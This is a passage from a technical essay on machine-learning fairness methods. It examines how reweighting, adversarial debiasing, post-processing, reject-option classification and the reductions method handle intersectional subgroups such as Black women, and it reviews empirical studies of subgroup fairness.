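| Sex | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| Race | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| Cell | 2 bits | 1 bit | 25% | 50% |

Anyone the classifier approves is either a Black man or a white woman, with equal probability. An adversary guessing only sex or only race is therefore still right only half the time. An adversary guessing the combination of race and sex can rule out two of the four possibilities and is right half the time.

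An adversary that does no better than chance has no influence on training. Its loss is lowest when its guesses don't depend on the predictor's output, so small changes in the predictor don't affect that loss, and ∇L_A is zero. Zhang and colleagues define the projection onto a zero gradient as zero, so the expression reduces to ∇L_P, as it would with no adversary.

Their paper leaves open whether several adversaries could together prevent biases in image recognition. For the 80/20 dataset, an adversary has to choose among the four combinations of race and sex. One adversary for race and another for sex would not be enough, since both stay at chance. A single adversary that gives separate answers for race and sex would not be enough either, because its loss is the sum of the two losses, which is 2 bits whether or not it sees the decision.

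When the adversaries are also given the true label, as equalised odds requires, the decision still doesn't help the single-attribute adversaries predict race or sex. Among people with favourable labels, men and women are equally common among both the approved and the refused, and the same is true for people with unfavourable labels. The decision still helps the adversary that predicts cells, but less than before, raising its accuracy from 40% with the label alone to 50%.

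Zhang and colleagues tested the equalised-odds version on Adult, a dataset of American census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated sex as the protected attribute and race as an ordinary input.

| Error rate | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

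Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant. But the model closed the gap in false negatives (high earners it missed) almost entirely by getting worse for men, and it barely improved for women.

Before tuning, training often settled on models closer to statistical parity than to equalised odds. It helped to raise α in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps while shrinking the predictor's step size. Zhang and colleagues call the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings quickly make it diverge. Their convergence argument also needs mathematical conditions that they acknowledge most neural networks do not meet.

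The adversary may fail to predict the group because the output is fair, because training went wrong, or because the adversary is too simple to use the group information in the output. If it can represent only linear relationships, for example, the theory guarantees only that no linear relationship remains. Similarly, if it predicts only one attribute at a time, the guarantee covers only each attribute separately, however well the adversary is tuned.

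### Post-processing

Hardt and colleagues adjust the trained classifier's decisions without changing the classifier itself. The adjusted decision depends on the original decision, the person's group and possibly a random draw. With two groups, four probabilities completely describe the adjustment. For each group a, p₁(a) is the probability that someone is finally approved if the classifier approved them, and p₀(a) is the probability that they are finally approved if it refused them. If the adjustment changes nothing, p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0 in both groups.

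Write r(a, y) for the classifier's original approval rate among people in group a with label y. The adjusted rate is:

r̃(a, y) = p₁(a) × r(a, y) + p₀(a) × [1 − r(a, y)]

The method then solves this problem:

- choose p₁(a) and p₀(a) for each group, all between 0 and 1;
- require r̃(a, y) = r̃(b, y) for y = 1 and for y = 0;
- minimise the expected error, Σₐ {P(A = a, Y = 0) × r̃(a, 0) + P(A = a, Y = 1) × [1 − r̃(a, 1)]}.

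Both the requirements and the error are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Equal opportunity keeps only the y = 1 requirement.

Suppose there are as many men as women and half of each would repay. The classifier's true positive rate is 80% for men and 60% for women, and its false positive rate is 20% for both. The best solution leaves women's decisions alone and sets p₁ = 0.73 and p₀ = 0.07 for men. It refuses a random 27% of the men originally approved and approves a random 7% of those originally refused. Men's true positive rate falls to 60%, and their false positive rate stays at 20%. Accuracy falls from 80% to 70% for men and stays at 70% for women. Random changes cannot improve the predictions for women, so the method has to make those for men worse. Hardt and colleagues see this as an incentive, because a lender who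 wants better decisions overall has to improve them for the worst-predicted group.

Now suppose the lender applies these probabilities by sex and someone checks the results by race. Let q be the original approval rate of white women and q′ that of Black women. Both groups have the same p₁ and p₀, because both consist of women, so their adjusted rates are:

white women: p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)q

Black women: p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)q′

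After the adjustment, the racial gap among women is (p₁ − p₀)(q − q′), which is the original gap multiplied by p₁ − p₀. Gaps in true and false positive rates are multiplied by the same factor, because the random changes don't depend on the label. The gap disappears only if p₁ = p₀, in which case the final decisions for women are random and don't depend on the original ones. In the example, the multiplier for women is 1, so their gap doesn't change. For men it is about 0.67, so a racial gap among them would shrink by about a third, but only because the adjustment changes some of their decisions at random.

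The program can have more than one optimal solution. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) shows that when exactly half the labels are favourable, adding the same amount to all four probabilities of one optimal solution gives another, as long as all four stay between 0 and 1. Choosing between these solutions does not help with race, because p₁ − p₀ is the same in all of them.

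Although this kind of adjustment cannot widen the racial gap within one sex, it can create an overall gap by race. Suppose the four groups are equal in size, white women's approval rate is 30 points above Black women's, and Black men's is 30 points above white men's. These gaps cancel, so there is no overall gap by race. If the adjustment by sex leaves the women's gap at 30 points but reduces the men's to 20, the overall approval rate for white people becomes 5 points higher than for Black people.

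On the 80/20 dataset, the toy classifier already has the same true and false positive rates for men and women, so the program sets the multiplier to 1 for both sexes and leaves every decision unchanged. The gap between white and Black women stays at 100 points. The method also allows the program to use the four race-and-sex cells, and this closes the gap. But everyone within a cell received the same original decision, so that decision cannot help predict which of them will repay. The program can therefore give all four cells equal rates only by approving everyone with the same probability.

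Many lenders have a score as well as a yes-or-no decision, and Hardt and colleagues show how to set a separate cut-off on that score for each group, sometimes by choosing at random between two. Equal opportunity needs only one fixed cut-off per group. Cut-offs set by sex treat women with the same score alike, but moving the women's cut-off can widen the gap in true positive rates between white and Black women. Suppose that, among women who would repay, 40% of white women and 30% of Black women score above 60, and another 30% of white women but only 5% of Black women score between 50 and 60. If the lender lowers the women's cut-off from 60 to 50 to match the men's true positive rate, the rate rises to 70% for white women and 35% for Black women, and the gap grows from 10 points to 35.

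### Reject-option classification

Reject-option classification, another form of post-processing, changes decisions only where the model is least certain, in a band of scores around the cut-off. Within the band, it gives the favourable decision to members of a group labelled unprivileged and the unfavourable one to members of a group labelled privileged. The documentation of AIF360, IBM's toolkit of fairness algorithms, credits the idea to a 2012 paper by Kamiran, Karim and Zhang. In the toolkit, the user chooses which groups get each label, and the default target is approval rates within 5 percentage points of each other.

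This makes some sense, because the original decisions are easiest to doubt in borderline cases. But the rule sorts people into only two groups, privileged and unprivileged, and someone can be privileged on one attribute and not on another. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants in each of four cells, one for each combination of race and sex, with ten in each cell scoring just above the cut-off and ten just below. The lender applies the rule first for sex and then for race, using the same scores and the same band both times.

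| | Original approval rate | After correcting for sex | After then correcting for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Black men | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| White women | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Black women | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Gap between men and women | 20 points | 0 | 20 points |
| Gap between white and Black people | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |

The correction for sex refuses ten Black men because they are men, although Black men's approval rate was already well below white men's and no higher than white women's. This leaves Black men and Black women with the same approval rate, the lowest of any group. The correction for race then approves all the Black men in the band and refuses all the white women in it, including the ten whom the correction for sex had approved, so the gap by sex returns in full.

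### Correcting one attribute after another

Chen and colleagues argue that, in all three families of methods, correcting for one protected attribute can undo the correction for another, so they handled the attributes simultaneously. Reweighting the data for race can upset the balance that the weights for sex created. Adversarial debiasing for race does not ensure that a model stays fair by sex, and post-processing its decisions for race can undo changes made for sex.

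Kamiran and Calders's ten job applicants happen to show this for reweighting, because the data also record whether each person is a native of the country. Here are the weighted hiring rates if we first reweight by sex, as in their paper, and then reweight the result by ethnicity:

| | Men | Women | Natives | Non-natives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80% | 40% | 83% | 25% |
| After reweighting by sex | 60% | 60% | 89% | 18% |
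| After reweighting by ethnicity as well | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Correcting for sex widens the gap by ethnicity from 58 to 70 points. Correcting for ethnicity then returns the gap by sex to almost exactly its original size. The hiring rate for non-native women is zero in every row because the data include two such women and neither was hired.

Survey statisticians have a better procedure, called raking, which alternates between the two corrections until both hold. It works when suitable weights exist, but none exist for these ten people. The one refused man would need enough weight to offset all four hired men. He is non-native, and only one non-native person was hired, so that much weight would leave the non-native group with far too many refusals. Even when raking succeeds, it balances each attribute separately. The 80/20 dataset is already balanced in that sense, so raking would not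 change it.

### The reductions method

The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues avoids this conflict by imposing all its constraints at once. For statistical parity, each constraint keeps one group's approval rate close to the overall rate. The algorithm gives each constraint a weight, trains a classifier with the current weights, raises the weights of the constraints it breaks, and repeats. Approving a person from group a carries a penalty of 1 if the person's label is unfavourable and 0 otherwise, plus λₐ/pₐ − Σλ, where pₐ is the group's share of the data, λₐ is the net weight for that group, and Σλ is the sum of the net weights over all groups. If men and women are equally numerous and the net weights are 0.1 for men and 0 for women, the added term is 0.1 for approving a man and −0.1 for approving a woman. Refusing someone carries a penalty of 1 if the label is favourable and 0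 otherwise. The result is a set of classifiers, one of which is drawn at random for each decision. The user sets how far a group's rate may differ from the overall rate, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard summaries of such methods, notes that the rates of two groups can differ by up to twice that amount.

In theory, the algorithm returns the most accurate classifier that meets the constraints, apart from statistical error and a small optimisation error. On the 80/20 dataset, that guarantee works against Black women. The toy classifier meets the constraints for race and for sex, so the net penalty weights stay at zero and the algorithm returns it as the best solution. If the constraints covered the four cells instead, the algorithm would have to equalise the cells. Agarwal and colleagues set such constraints in one experiment on the Adult dataset, using the four combinations of sex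 and a white/non-white split as the protected attribute. They also offer a simpler version that searches a grid of penalty weights, but with four groups the grid would need three dimensions for statistical parity and six for equalised odds, which they considered too much computation.

### Why the choice of algorithm makes no difference here

Hardt and colleagues call a fairness test "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the decision and the protected attribute. The algorithms above use only this information to detect disparities, and reweighting doesn't even use the decision. If the attribute is sex, none of them can detect a difference in fairness between two classifiers with the same joint distribution of sex, label and decision.

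Compare the toy classifier with a better-informed one that approves 80% of the people with favourable labels and 20% of the others *in every cell*. The better-informed classifier satisfies equalised odds for Black women as fully as for anyone else. The toy classifier refuses every Black woman. Yet for the 400 applicants, both produce this table:

| | Favourable label | Unfavourable label |
|---|---|---|
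| Women | 80 of 100 approved | 20 of 100 approved |
| Men | 80 of 100 approved | 20 of 100 approved |

The two classifiers also have identical tables by race. So an adversary guessing sex does equally badly against both, the linear program by sex changes neither, and the reductions method finds no violation in either. A stronger adversary or a tighter tolerance would make no difference, because neither table contains the information that distinguishes the two classifiers.

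Each algorithm equalises only over the groups it is given, but those groups need not be men and women. Reweighting's weights are defined for any grouping in which every combination of group and label occurs, an adversary can be trained to predict which of four groups a person belongs to, and Hardt and colleagues say that their proof extends directly to attributes with more than two values. AIF360's version of reweighting accepts either one attribute or a list. But Kobayashi and Nakao observed in 2020 that most methods had dealt with only one protected attribute. Kamiran and Calders corrected for sex alone, as did Zhang and colleagues, although both teams used American census data that also recorded race.

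## Does training for marginal fairness bring subgroup fairness on real data?

The 80/20 dataset is a worst case because its disparities cancel exactly, leaving nothing for single-attribute methods to correct. These methods may work better on real data. If a classifier treats women worse than men and Black people worse than white people, closing those two gaps could also remove most of the harm to Black women.

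Kearns, Neel and colleagues, who introduced the term "fairness gerrymandering", investigated whether the problem was "only a theoretical curiosity" or would turn up in standard classifiers that satisfy marginal constraints. They posted their paper, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, in 2018 and presented it in January 2019. By "rich subgroup fairness", they mean that a statistic is nearly equal across a very large, structured family of subgroups, with each gap weighted by the subgroup's size.

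### The 2019 experiment

Kearns and colleagues trained some classifiers with the reductions method, constrained to equalise false positive rates on each protected attribute separately. They trained others with their own subgroup algorithm, which repeatedly finds the subgroup with the largest size-weighted violation and retrains the classifier to reduce that violation. They then ran the same search, which they call an auditor, on the models from both methods and compared the violations at each level of accuracy.

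| Dataset | Records | What the classifier predicts | Features | Protected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High rate of violent crime | 128 | 18 (race) |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 10 | 4 (race, income, age, gender) |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 30 | 5 (age, gender, relationship, alcohol use) |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of at least $50,000 | 14 | 3 (age, race, gender) |

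The original Adult and Law School datasets are much larger, but in each, one label is far more common than the other. The experiment used random samples in which the two labels were about equally common.

All the classifiers were linear, meaning that they add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, but this does not rule out the problem in advance. A single linear classifier that uses only race and sex cannot reproduce the toy classifier, but the reductions method draws one classifier at random from a set, and a random mixture can come close. Suppose one linear classifier approves only Black men, another approves only white women, and a coin flip determines which one is used for each applicant. Black men and white women are then approved half the time and everyone else never, yet if the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 25% for men, women, Black people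 and white people.

On three of the four datasets, training for marginal fairness led to much worse subgroup fairness than training for subgroup fairness directly. The result was clearest on Communities and Crime. With no fairness constraint, the classifier had an error rate of 12% and a subgroup violation of 0.026. The subgroup algorithm reduced the violation to below 0.005 but raised the error rate to 16%. Its advantage over the marginal method grew quickly as the fairness constraint became stricter.

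Kearns and colleagues interpret 0.026 as a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, since 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.026. By the same calculation, 0.005 is a 5-point gap. Strictly, the gap is weighted by the share of all communities that are both in the subgroup and not high-crime. If the subgroup held a tenth of all communities and 70% of them were not high-crime, the weight would be 0.07, and 0.026 would mean a gap of about 37 points. With a weight of one half, it would mean a gap of about 5 points.

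A violation of 0.026 among 1,994 communities means the worst subgroup had about 52 (0.026 × 1,994) more or fewer false positives than it would have had at the overall rate. After subgroup training, the difference was below 10.

This reading makes the Student result look less impressive. The subgroup algorithm reduced the violation to zero with a 2% increase in error, while the marginal method got no lower than 0.002 and increased error by more than 3%. But 0.002 of 396 students is less than one student. The difference in error is also small for a dataset of this kind. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 76.8%, with a spread of 1.8 points, across 20 random splits of the Student data into training and test sets.

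On the Student dataset, marginal and subgroup unfairness had no visible relationship. Making the classifier fairer on each attribute sometimes made it fairer to subgroups and sometimes didn't. On the other three datasets, lowering marginal unfairness also lowered subgroup unfairness, but by less than the subgroup algorithm did. On every dataset, the first large reduction in marginal unfairness lowered accuracy little or not at all.

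On Law School, unlike on the other datasets, marginal training did almost as well as subgroup training. Having few protected features to cross can't alone explain this, because Law School has four and Adult, where marginal training left a large gap, has only three.

### How far the 2019 result reaches

Kearns and colleagues measured all their results on the same records they used for training. That suits a study of how the algorithms behave, but it favours the method with more constraints. An algorithm can equalise error rates across many small groups in the 396 students it was trained on without doing so for new students. Kearns and colleagues list tests on new data as future work.

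The auditor is a fast approximation, so it can miss the worst subgroup, and any violation it finds is only a lower bound on the largest one. The subgroup algorithm also trained its models against this auditor, so it may understate their unfairness. To check, the researchers protected only two attributes of Communities and Crime, the percentages of white and Black residents, and computed the violation directly for 400 subgroups. The largest violation fell from 0.028 to under 0.0028 over 1,301 rounds of training. The approximation evidently worked with two attributes, but such an exhaustive check is not practical with 18.

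The subgroups can also combine several cells, because each one consists of the records whose weighted sum of protected features passes a threshold. Suppose "Black", "female" and "over 40" each count as 1 when true and 0 when false. The people with a sum of at least 3 are Black women over 40, who form one cell. The people with a sum of at least 2 also form a valid subgroup, but it merges four cells. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prefer plain combinations of attributes because they want to identify a single disadvantaged subgroup, not a union of pieces of several. A merged subgroup is also larger, which can give it a higher size-weighted score than any of its cells. The 2019 violations therefore do not show that a particular cell, such as Black women, fared badly.

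Some of the violations may come from coarse grouping rather than from crossing attributes. The reductions method needs discrete groups, so Kearns and colleagues split each continuous attribute at its mean before marginal training. A town where 30% of residents are Black and one where 90% are could then count as the same group. The auditor used the actual percentages, so it could distinguish such towns. A marginal method with finer groups might have reduced the violations.

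That matters most for Communities and Crime, where each record is a place, not a person. A false positive there is a community that the classifier wrongly predicts to be violent. Kim and colleagues also treat 18 of the dataset's attributes as protected, including each community's racial make-up, income per head by racial group, and measures of language and immigration. The study's clearest results therefore concern communities of different racial make-up and don't show how race and sex combine for an individual.

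### What the study did not test

Popoola and Sheppard (2026) cite "Kearns et al. 2019" for a much broader finding in their survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. They write in section 10.2 that common fairness algorithms, "including reweighting, adversarial debiasing, and post-processing", frequently satisfy marginal constraints while leaving substantial violations for intersectional subgroups. The study described above is the only 2019 paper by Kearns and co-authors in their reference list.

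The 2019 study does not support the claim. The only marginal method it tests is the reductions method, so it has no results for adversarial debiasing or post-processing. "Reweighting" could loosely describe the reductions method, but the term normally refers to Kamiran and Calders' method, which the study did not test either.

In section 10.4, Popoola and Sheppard describe the same paper more accurately, as a comparison in which the subgroup algorithm outperformed standard constrained training on subgroup measures. They also report their own comparison with adversarial learning, reductions and reweighting, but it measures how stable the *explanations* of a model's decisions are across subgroups, so it cannot supply the missing evidence. Arithmetic shows that the three families can leave cells unequal, but the 2019 study doesn't show how often they do.

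### A better result for marginal constraints

Subramanian and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2021, using text classifiers and held-out test data. One classifier detects hate speech in tweets, with the 80 groups of authors described earlier. They trained it on 23,000 tweets and tested it on 5,000. The other reads short online biographies and decides whether the person is a nurse or a surgeon. Its protected attributes are gender and whether the person's country is wealthy, which makes eight groups. In the biographies, 90% of the surgeons are men and 87% of the nurses are women.

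They compared two ways of reducing bias. The first, a constrained model, minimises error while keeping each group's true positive rate close to the overall rate:

γ_g × |TPR_g − TPR| ≤ ν

Here ν is the tolerance. The weight γ_g is either 1 or the inverse of the share of positive labels in group g. The inverse weight sets a tighter limit for groups with a smaller share of positives. If 10% of a group's tweets are hate speech, that weight is 10, so a tolerance of 0.5 allows a gap of 5 percentage points. Inverse weighting is nearly the opposite of the size-weighted score, which relaxes the limit for small groups.

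The second method, iterative nullspace projection, works on a model that has already learned to represent texts. Such a model turns each text into a list of numbers. The method trains a linear classifier to predict a protected attribute from those numbers, then removes the direction that the classifier relied on. If the classifier's weights are w, a text with numbers x becomes:

x − (w·x / w·w) w

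With w = (1, 1) and x = (5, 1), the result is (2, −2), whose weighted sum is zero. Every text now has a weighted sum of zero, so that classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Other directions may still reveal the attribute, so the procedure repeats several times before a final classifier learns the actual task from what is left.

Removing information about race and sex separately can leave information about their combination. Suppose one of the numbers follows the pattern of the toy classifier, high for Black men and white women and low for everyone else. That number doesn't help a linear classifier predict race or sex, but it does help one separate Black women from everyone else. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to photographs of faces and treats sex and age as one attribute with four values.

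However, projection is impractical with many groups. With 80 groups, each round would remove 80 dimensions, and performance on hate speech dropped drastically after four rounds. Subramanian and colleagues therefore removed, in each round, only the main direction that the classifiers had in common.

They applied both methods to marginal groups, to cells, and to all groups that fix at least one attribute. For each method, they picked the least biased model that lost at most 5% or 10% of performance on a development set, then measured it on the test set. The table shows the largest and average gaps between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate, in percentage points and not weighted by group size.

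| Method and groups | Hate speech, 5% | Hate speech, 10% | Occupations, 5% | Occupations, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 33.8 / 10.2 | 33.8 / 10.2 | 35.0 / 10.0 | 35.0 / 10.0 |
| Constraints, marginal groups | 23.0 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 3.1 | 13.4 / 4.1 | 10.2 / 2.8 |
| Constraints, cells | 25.4 / 6.3 | 17.2 / 4.3 | 22.5 / 6.5 | 11.0 / 2.8 |
| Constraints, all groups | 13.5 / 5.9 | 15.0 / 4.7 | 17.0 / 4.9 | 13.7 / 3.5 |
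| Projection, marginal groups | 33.3 / 7.9 | 24.2 / 7.6 | 29.1 / 8.7 | 29.1 / 8.7 |
| Projection, cells | 31.2 / 8.3 | 25.8 / 6.4 | 31.3 / 9.0 | 31.3 / 9.0 |
| Projection, all groups | 45.3 / 8.6 | 19.9 / 5.4 | 24.2 / 9.0 | 22.4 / 8.8 |

*Each entry gives the maximum, then the average.*

On the occupations data, marginal constraints did at least as well as anything else, including constraints on cells or on all groups. They cut the largest violation from 35.0 points to 13.4 and the average from 10.0 to 4.1 with the smaller allowance.

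The results on hate speech are less clear-cut. Marginal constraints more than halved the average violation and gave the lowest average of any method, according to the paper's figures, though its text credits the constraints on all groups with the lowest average. An auditor who looked only at the average would therefore choose the marginal model, even though the worst-treated group gained much less. That group's violation was still 23.0 points with the smaller allowance and 27.4 with the larger one, against 13.5 and 15.0 when the constraints covered all 80 groups.

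The maximum is a noisy measure, though. If half of the roughly 5,400 test biographies are of nurses, only about 68 of those nurses come from less wealthy countries, and about nine of the 68 are men if the overall proportion holds. One person more or less would change that group's rate by 11 points. Small differences between the maxima in the table are therefore weak evidence, but the difference on hate speech is larger and appears with both allowances.

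### Why the two studies differ

The studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. In both, marginal training usually reduced subgroup unfairness. They disagree about how much remained.

Weighting groups by size does not explain the disagreement. Subramanian and colleagues gave small groups full weight, which should have made marginal training look worse in their study, not better.

The number and kind of groups probably explain part of the difference in results. Marginal checks miss only one pattern of disparity with two attributes, but 11 with four. This fits the text results, where marginal constraints were enough for occupations but left a large worst-case disparity on hate speech. Half of the eight occupation groups are also marginal groups, which the constraints target directly. The 2019 auditor, by contrast, could search a very large family of weighted combinations for the worst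 one. But the number of attributes can't explain all of it, since Adult has three protected features and Law School has four.

Whether training for marginal fairness helps subgroups also depends on the original disparities. In the biographies, gender and occupation are closely linked, so much of the classifier's bias is plausibly related to gender alone. If so, correcting for gender helps every subgroup of women or men. The errors on the Student and Adult datasets may not follow a single attribute in this way.

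Another possible explanation is that one study used training data and the other used test data. The closest later check is a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues. They trained small neural networks with a penalty on either marginal gaps in approval rate or the worst size-weighted gap between a cell's approval rate and the overall rate, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. The subgroup penalty was their own adaptation of the Kearns approach, so this is not an exact replication.

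The results again depended on the dataset. On Adult, with four attributes, and on Dutch census records, with two, the two penalties performed about equally on subgroup fairness. On CivilComments, a set of online comments with 24 subgroups by sex, race and religion, the marginal penalty did worse. On Communities and Crime, neither kind of fairness reliably led to the other. A third method, which penalised gaps in both the marginal groups and the larger subgroups, beat the marginal penalty on both measures. But 1,175 of the 1,180 subgroups in those data each contain at most 1% of the records, so none of them can score above 0.01 on the size-weighted measure, however badly the classifier treats them.

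The Adult dataset is the most informative case, because Kearns and colleagues found a large gap there and Kim and colleagues found none. Testing on new data cannot explain the difference, since the two penalties also performed almost identically on Kim and colleagues' *training* data. The studies also differ in the statistic, the type of model, the family of subgroups and the sample size (2,021 people against 48,842), and neither study varied these one at a time.

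## What happens at the intersections when the standard methods are compared?

The 2019 experiment left out reweighting, adversarial debiasing and post-processing, but other researchers have compared all three. In some of these comparisons, the algorithm corrects for a single attribute, such as sex, while in others it receives race and sex together.

Critics say these methods make a model fair by race and by sex but leave Black women worse off. To support this claim, researchers need to find small gaps by race and by sex, and a large gap between groups defined by both, in the same model after applying the method. Most of the comparisons include only one of these two measurements.

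### Correcting for one attribute

Kobayashi and Nakao tested four standard methods on the Adult and COMPAS datasets: massaging (which is related to reweighting but swaps labels), adversarial debiasing, reject-option classification and equalised-odds post-processing. Each method corrected for sex alone or for race alone. They scored the results by the largest distance between any race-and-sex group's rate and the overall rate, calculated as both a difference and a ratio for each of three criteria.

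Their version of equalised odds is lenient because it averages the true and false positive rates. A cell with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% gets the same average as a cell with 60% and 40%, although the classifier is much better at telling people apart in the first cell.

These are the differences on Adult, in percentage points:

| Criterion | Ordinary classifier | Kobayashi and Nakao's own method |
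|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 28 | 4 at most |
| Equalised odds (averaged) | 19 | 3 at most |
| Equal opportunity | 22 | 8 at most |

The ratio score for statistical parity was 0.74 before treatment. If the same cell produced both this score and the 28-point gap, the classifier predicted a high income for about 10% of that cell and 38% of everyone. The cell is presumably non-white women, who make up 6% of the dataset.

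The paper charts the standard methods' results but doesn't give the numbers. According to its text, most of the methods narrowed the cell gap on the Adult dataset somewhat, but the result depended on which attribute they corrected for. Adversarial debiasing did worse than no treatment on equalised odds and equal opportunity.

Kobayashi and Nakao's method beat the standard ones in every setting, but the comparison was uneven. Their method applies a standard algorithm to every pair of cells, combines the results by vote, and then sets a cut-off for each cell to try to keep the measured disparity under 3 points. The standard methods were given only one attribute and ran with the toolkit's default settings, so it isn't surprising that they did worse. The paper doesn't report the gaps by race and by sex after treatment, so we can't tell whether any of the treated models would have passed a single-attribute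 test.

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 11 methods and five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, one on customers who may miss payments, and two years of an American healthcare survey. They trained four types of model on each dataset and repeated everything 20 times with new random splits into training and test data. When a method targeted one attribute, they checked what happened to the other. Ten combinations of dataset and target attribute, four model types and three fairness measures gave 120 scenarios per method.

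| Method | Other attribute got worse | Got worse with a "large effect" |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64.2% | 40.0% |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Reject-option classification | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Average of all 11 methods | 57.5% | 29.1% |

A method with no systematic effect on fairness for the other attribute would still make it slightly worse about half the time, so the figure for reweighting is not evidence of harm. The "large effect" column is more informative. A large effect here means that the treated runs differed significantly from the untreated ones, and that a randomly chosen treated run was worse than a randomly chosen untreated one at least about 71% of the time. This measures how consistent a change is rather than how big, so a gap that grew from 10.0 to 10.5 points in every run would count as a large effect.

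The good result for equalised-odds post-processing fits the earlier formula, in which randomly changing decisions according to sex can shrink the racial gap within each sex but not widen it. Reject-option classification does badly because, as in the earlier loan example, it corrects for sex by refusing non-white men and approving white women in borderline cases.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the harm depends on how the two attributes are related. If people who are privileged on one attribute tend to be privileged on the other, correcting for one should help with both. Across the ten tasks, the share of scenarios with harm tended to be lower where privilege overlapped more (correlation −0.64). This evidence is thin, because the ten tasks come from only five datasets, and privilege on the two attributes is barely correlated in any of them (−0.07 to 0.10). The two years of the healthcare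 survey have nearly identical overlap, yet correcting for one attribute made the other worse in about 69% of scenarios for one year and 50% for the other year.

A later comparison, *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025), tested seven methods on ten tasks with six types of model. It did not include reweighting, adversarial debiasing or equalised-odds post-processing. Five of the seven methods changed the gap on the untargeted attribute by less than 5% on average. The other two, which generate artificial training examples to balance the data, roughly doubled the gap in approval rates on the untargeted attribute.

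The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both tested FairMask, a method that replaces people's recorded protected attributes with ones predicted from their other data. In Chen and colleagues' test, it made fairness worse for the other attribute in half the scenarios. In the 2025 test, it changed the other attribute's three gaps by −0.8%, 3.5% and 2.6% on average. Many small changes in both directions would produce both results. Both studies also found that Fair-SMOTE, one of the two methods that generate examples, did serious damage.

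These results concern the other attribute as a whole, not the groups where race and sex cross. If a correction for sex widens the gap by race, an ordinary check by race will show it. The results are a good reason to run both checks, but not an example of fairness gerrymandering.

### Correcting for both attributes together

Chen and colleagues then gave each method both attributes at once and measured the largest gap between cells. They tested 60 scenarios, combining five datasets, four model types and three measures. The changes below are averages in percentage points, and a negative number means a smaller gap. "Average odds" is the same lenient average of true and false positive rates that Kobayashi and Nakao used.

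| Method | Scenarios where cells improved | Approval-rate gap | Average-odds gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 90.0% | −3.0 | −3.6 | −4.0 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 36.7% | −0.4 | +3.2 | +4.6 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 85.0% | −3.8 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Reject-option classification | 6.7% | +10.4 | +8.5 | +6.9 |

Reweighting and equalised-odds post-processing usually helped, by 3 or 4 points. Reweighting reduced accuracy by only 0.2% on average, compared with 1.6% for post-processing.

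A model that gives everyone the same answer has no gaps, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a method is good. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with a crude alternative that replaces more and more of the model's predictions with the most common answer. Reweighting gave a better trade-off between fairness and performance than this alternative in 76.9% of cases. It made both worse in 8.9%.

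A scenario counts as improved if the average gap over 20 runs is smaller than before by any amount, even if it only drops from 20 points to 19, so "improved in 90% of scenarios" does not mean that 90% of scenarios are fair.

Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) give an extreme example of the difference in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*. They post-processed a classifier on Adult using the cells formed by sex, two age bands and five racial categories. Before treatment, the ε for false positive rates was about 8.14, meaning one cell's estimated rate was more than 3,000 times another's. Ratios like that arise when a small cell has almost no false positives. They then limited ε to 2.15, which cut the permitted ratio by a factor of 400 but still allows one cell's false positive rate to be 8.6 times another's. Meeting the 80% rule would require an ε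 of about 0.22.

Chen and colleagues' paper reports changes in the gaps but not the gaps that remained. Readers can't calculate the remaining gaps from the average percentage changes it lists, because a tiny gap that doubles counts as much as a large one that doubles. For Fair-SMOTE, the approval-rate gap fell by an average of 0.4 points, but the average percentage change was a 15.2% increase.

The remaining gaps can be worked out from a second comparison, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Drives Fairness*, which has the same lead author. It adds a German credit dataset and treats age as a third protected attribute in COMPAS. Subtracting each method's average improvement from the average gap before treatment gives the following, in percentage points:

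| Method | Approval-rate gap | Average-odds gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 19.5 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| Reweighting | 17.0 | 14.8 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 21.5 | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Equalised-odds post-processing | 15.3 | 14.0 | 16.3 |
| GRY | 12.6 | 11.6 | 15.2 |
| FairHOME | 11.6 | 9.4 | 10.4 |

GRY, like the subgroup algorithm of Kearns and colleagues, sets a learner against an auditor. FairHOME is the paper's own method, so the comparison may favour it.

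After reweighting, the best-treated cell still had an approval rate 17 points above the worst-treated one on average. Equalised-odds post-processing left a gap of 15 points. Both results are improvements, but neither is close to equality. Some of each gap is chance, because the score subtracts the lowest of several noisy rates from the highest and so comes out above zero even for a perfectly fair model.

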